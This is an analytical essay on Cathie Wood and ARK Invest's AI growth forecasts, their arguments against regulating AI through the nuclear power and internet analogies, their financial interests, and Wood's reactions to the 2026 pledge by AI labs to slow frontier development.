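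### The forecasts in *Big Ideas 2026*

The European investors' edition of ARK Invest's annual research report, *Big Ideas 2026* (2026), forecasts that yearly investment in data center systems will triple from about $500 billion in 2025 to about $1.5 trillion in 2030. That is growth of 25% a year, slightly slower than the 30% ARK gives for the period since ChatGPT appeared, so the forecast requires the boom to continue but not to speed up.

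ARK expects the world economy to be growing by 7.3% a year by 2030, Krasnova reports for the financial news site Oninvest. An outside summary, *ARK Invest — Big Ideas 2026* (2026), compares this with the International Monetary Fund's 3.1% and says that capital investment alone could add 1.9 percentage points. More than two points of the gap would then have to come from elsewhere, presumably from higher productivity. The world economy would double in about ten years at 7.3% growth, compared with about 23 years at 3.1%. According to CEOInterviews, Wood said on CNBC in the autumn of 2026 that she still expected real growth above 7% over the next three to five years.

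ARK also thinks that innovative companies' share of global stock market value could rise from about 20% to about 70% by 2030. The share of all other companies would then fall from 80% to 30%. For those other companies to keep their present value, global stock markets would have to grow to about 2.7 times their size in five years, or nearly 22% a year. If markets grow much more slowly, the forecast implies that the other companies will lose a great deal of value, or that ARK will come to count many of them as innovative.

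ARK is optimistic about demand mainly because it assumes AI will keep getting cheaper. *Big Ideas 2026* reports that the price of a given level of coding ability fell 91% between April and December 2025, from $3.50 to $0.32 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A lab selling at the lower price needs about eleven times the volume to earn the same revenue. As evidence that volume can keep up, ARK cites OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, where use rose 25-fold in about a year. But the $3.50 model was OpenAI's, and the $0.32 model came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that gives its models away. Lower prices can therefore be very good for the economy and still hurt the labs ARK has invested in.

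Wood told Morningstar in early 2026 that ARK's models rest on Wright's Law, which holds that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the percentage is 20%, three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the total, cut the cost by about half. Anything that slows production therefore delays the results ARK forecasts. The interviewer asked whether timing, regulation, competition or human behavior would most likely be to blame if ARK's main ideas failed. Wood instead said the biggest risk was "more macro", meaning a worldwide depression.

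Earlier in the interview, Wood discussed regulation in connection with self-driving cars, about which she concedes ARK was too optimistic. etf.com's *Cathie Wood: AI Will Drive the Next New Wave of Innovation* (2025) reports that in April 2025 she was still predicting that Tesla's robotaxi would be safer than a human driver by the end of that year. Less than a year later, she said that technology was no longer the problem and that "regulation has to catch up". By her own account, the earlier delay was technical, because Tesla took years to perfect its system. Given her record, she should be slow to blame the next delay on regulators, though she may be right about particular states.

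### The case against regulating AI

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that dismisses the fear of AI killing people and argues that companies should be free to build it as fast as they can. Wood's first known contribution to the debate was a tweet thanking him for his "perspective and inspiration", which TheStreet reported in *Cathie Wood Thanks Billionaire Entrepreneur for His Bold Perspective*. She wrote about how AI could transform lives and did not mention regulation, so the tweet shows that she sympathized with Andreessen's view, but not that she agreed with everything in the essay.

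In April 2024, the week ARK announced its OpenAI stake, Winton told Bloomberg Television that nuclear power was "effectively derailed because of the regulatory burdens put upon it" in the 1970s. He said the same could happen to AI if people worry about something "and so we deny ourselves of all the benefits". ARK repeats this history in *Big Ideas 2026*, with a chart that shows the cost of American nuclear power falling until 1975 and then departing from that trend.

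Wood prefers to compare AI to the internet. She told an audience in Toronto in July 2024 that people had talked a lot about regulating the internet in the 1990s, and that if governments had done so, "We wouldn't have Uber or Airbnb or anything like that". *AI is tech sector's 'biggest catalyst' for innovation* (Deschamps and Shin, 2024) also quotes her advice to companies facing regulators: "Half the solution is understanding the problem".

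After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Wood welcomed the prospect of deregulation and said that new rules with crypto and AI as "a primary focus" would make a lot of sense, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Coinlive. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones at much lower cost, and the Nasdaq 100 index fell 3% in a day. Wood concluded that competition was already cutting costs and that "now is not the time to regulate it heavily". *Cathie Wood welcomes AI competition as DeepSeek could lower costs* (Catelli, 2025) reports that she again compared AI's stage of development to that of the internet in the early 1990s.

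In her 2026 shareholder letter, Wood extends the argument to whole countries and blames excessive regulation for weaker private investment outside the United States. Regulation may well be part of the reason, but the United States also has deeper capital markets, most of the companies that build large data centers, and cheaper energy than much of Europe. It is hard to separate these causes by comparing countries.

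### Nuclear power and the internet as precedents

The nuclear comparison is persuasive. Countries that gave up on nuclear plants burned more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year. People blame regulators for accidents but seldom for power plants that were never built, so regulators have reason to be too cautious. AI rules could do similar harm if they delayed a diagnostic tool that would have saved lives.

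But nuclear power had other troubles besides regulation. American electricity demand grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made it very expensive to finance plants that took a decade to build. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 then hardened public opposition and led regulators to tighten their rules further. Accidents can hold back a technology just as rules can, so someone who wants AI to avoid nuclear power's fate has a reason to want rules that prevent accidents.

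Aviation supports this reply. Governments certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate every crash, and flying became safer and much more common. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the scientists known as the godfathers of AI wants governments to treat AI like other critical technologies, such as medicine or aviation. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested judging AI as we judge airlines, by whether they arrive on time and don't crash (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

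The internet is a weaker precedent than nuclear power. Congress legislated for it in the 1990s, and one of those laws, Section 230, deliberately protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. That protection did a lot to create the media industry Wood praises. Uber and Airbnb entered taxi and lodging markets that cities already regulated. Many cities later wrote rules for the two companies, and both are still large.

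The comparison is also outdated. In the early 1990s the internet was mostly a tool for universities and enthusiasts, so a policy mistake would have harmed few people. ARK reports that consumers are adopting AI much faster than they adopted the internet. If AI companies are worth trillions of dollars and their products are spreading that fast, then by ARK's own evidence it is probably no longer too early to regulate AI.

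Neither Wood nor Winton says much about which rules would be harmful. Wood objects to regulating "heavily" and speaks of a "light touch", which leaves room for some rules. A duty to report safety tests would cost a lab with billions in revenue very little, but requiring a licence for every new model might delay each release by months. The nuclear story is a warning about licensing of this kind and has little bearing on reporting duties.

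### State laws and Congress

In 2026 politicians in Washington were debating whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate had rejected an attempt to stop states from regulating it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Trump demanded a single federal standard that November, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state laws will need support from both parties.

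Wood is not known to have commented on that draft or on any state's AI law. Her closest remark, in the Morningstar interview, concerns self-driving cars. She complained of "50 state regulators" and said that because cars cross state lines, "it should be national transportation regulation". The same reasoning would favor a single federal standard for chatbots, which cross state lines even more easily, but that standard could be strict or lenient.

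On 9 April 2026 xAI, an ARK holding that was by then part of SpaceX, sued to block Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and the court soon blocked enforcement, according to Jung. Colorado's legislators then moved to replace the act with a narrower one. ARK's clients stood to gain from xAI's victory, if only slightly.

### Does the money explain the argument?

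Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, wrote that venture capitalists "have a vested interest in letting AI run wild". Lazzaro did not name Wood, but the description fits her business. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* lists "regulatory hurdles" among the risks of investing in innovation, so the firm accepts that rules can reduce its clients' returns. In November 2024, Fortune reported in a headline that small investors could bet on Musk's private companies through ARK and perhaps profit from his closeness to Trump.

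The Venture Fund bought its Anthropic shares in March 2023, before Wood made any of the remarks on AI rules described here, so nothing shows that she held these views before she had a stake. But ARK's fee on $1.05 million of Anthropic shares was only about $29,000 a year, which is unlikely to explain her praise of Marc Andreessen. ARK's exchange-traded funds had far more money in Tesla, whose value depends heavily on AI and on permission to run driverless cars. If self-interest shaped Wood's early views, it more likely came from the Tesla holdings.

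The Venture Fund's yearly fee has grown to nearly $36 million. The three companies would account for about $9 million of that if they still had their May weights. Their names also help ARK sell the fund, and that is probably worth more to ARK than the fee on their shares.

Wood makes the same complaint about other industries. She blamed "too much regulation" for the US nearly losing its footing in crypto, and in early 2026 she said that the country was "strangling" health care with "too much focus on safety, and not enough on efficacy". These statements suggest a general philosophy, but ARK also runs a Bitcoin fund and a genomics fund. Because she invests in nearly everything she wants deregulated, her statements do little to show whether she is motivated by libertarian conviction or financial interest.

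An investor who already owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic might also gain from strict rules, which can protect established labs because start-ups can't afford the lawyers and testing. Kahan (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, accepts that the dangers of AI are real but suspects that lab leaders who call for regulation have financial motives, such as hindering competitors. Critics therefore accuse both investors who oppose rules and executives who support them of acting for money. Both accusations may be justified, but they don't establish whether a particular rule is good.

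Wood's financial interest is a reason to discount what listeners have to take on trust, such as her forecasts and her choice of examples. A fund manager with AI shares to sell is more likely to cite nuclear power than aviation. Anyone can check her historical claims, so her interest is no reason to reject them. Her nuclear argument is partly right and her internet argument is weak, regardless of what she owns.

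### When the labs asked to slow down

Leaders of the companies ARK invests in have often been more supportive of regulation than ARK. Lazzaro reports that at a closed Senate forum in September 2023, Musk warned that AI could threaten civilization, and all the executives present raised their hands when asked whether government needed to regulate AI.

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the development of the most advanced models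 because their abilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. Policymakers had mixed reactions, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). OpenAI also gave its safety work as the reason for not going public that year.

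Within days, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞), Wood called the pledge a positive step that would help secure the industry's development. Having lived through the technology and telecoms bubble, she was glad to hear industry leaders warn of risks this time, and she repeated her remark from Toronto that understanding a problem is half of solving it.

Wood can welcome the slowdown and still dislike regulation, as long as the slowdown is voluntary. But a voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain, because a lab that waits loses customers to rivals that don't. Huamani and Chan note that the industry's proposals depend on cooperation and, to an extent, on government regulation. Wood endorsed the slowdown without saying whether she accepts regulation as a means of achieving it. Trump, whose lighter approach to regulation she had praised, called the talk of danger a hoax. ABC News'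 *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco were cheering his hands-off policy in October.

Wood has addressed catastrophic risk only in passing. Two Anthropic researchers had warned that the danger of AI killing people was growing, and she called this "too absurd", according to the Hong Kong paper's Chinese translation. She added that it was an excellent opportunity to draw the world's attention to cybersecurity. She was probably responding to an estimate by Anthropic staff that the chance of human extinction within a decade is more than 10%, which was described in a broadcast carried by the American public television station TPT. The estimate may be far too high, but venture investors routinely invest on one-in-ten chances, and calling the estimate absurd does not explain why the risk should be as low as, say,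 one in a thousand.

In February 2026 Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI agents push unemployment to 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% by June 2028. Wood replied that ARK instead expected a boom in new businesses and productivity, according to Asianet Newsable's *ARK's Cathie Wood Rebuts Citrini AI Thought Piece*. She conceded short-term disruption and said the better outcome depended on people using AI tools to solve problems and create markets.

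Wood tends to see benefits in delays. She told Morningstar that a bad recession would make new technologies a "coiled spring", ready to take off afterwards. In November 2026, after US shares lost $3 trillion in value, she said that limits on power and data centers could strengthen the AI industry by making companies spend with more discipline, according to International Business Times UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom* (2026). She has not said the same about delays that regulators impose, although a mandatory safety test could also make companies more careful with their money.
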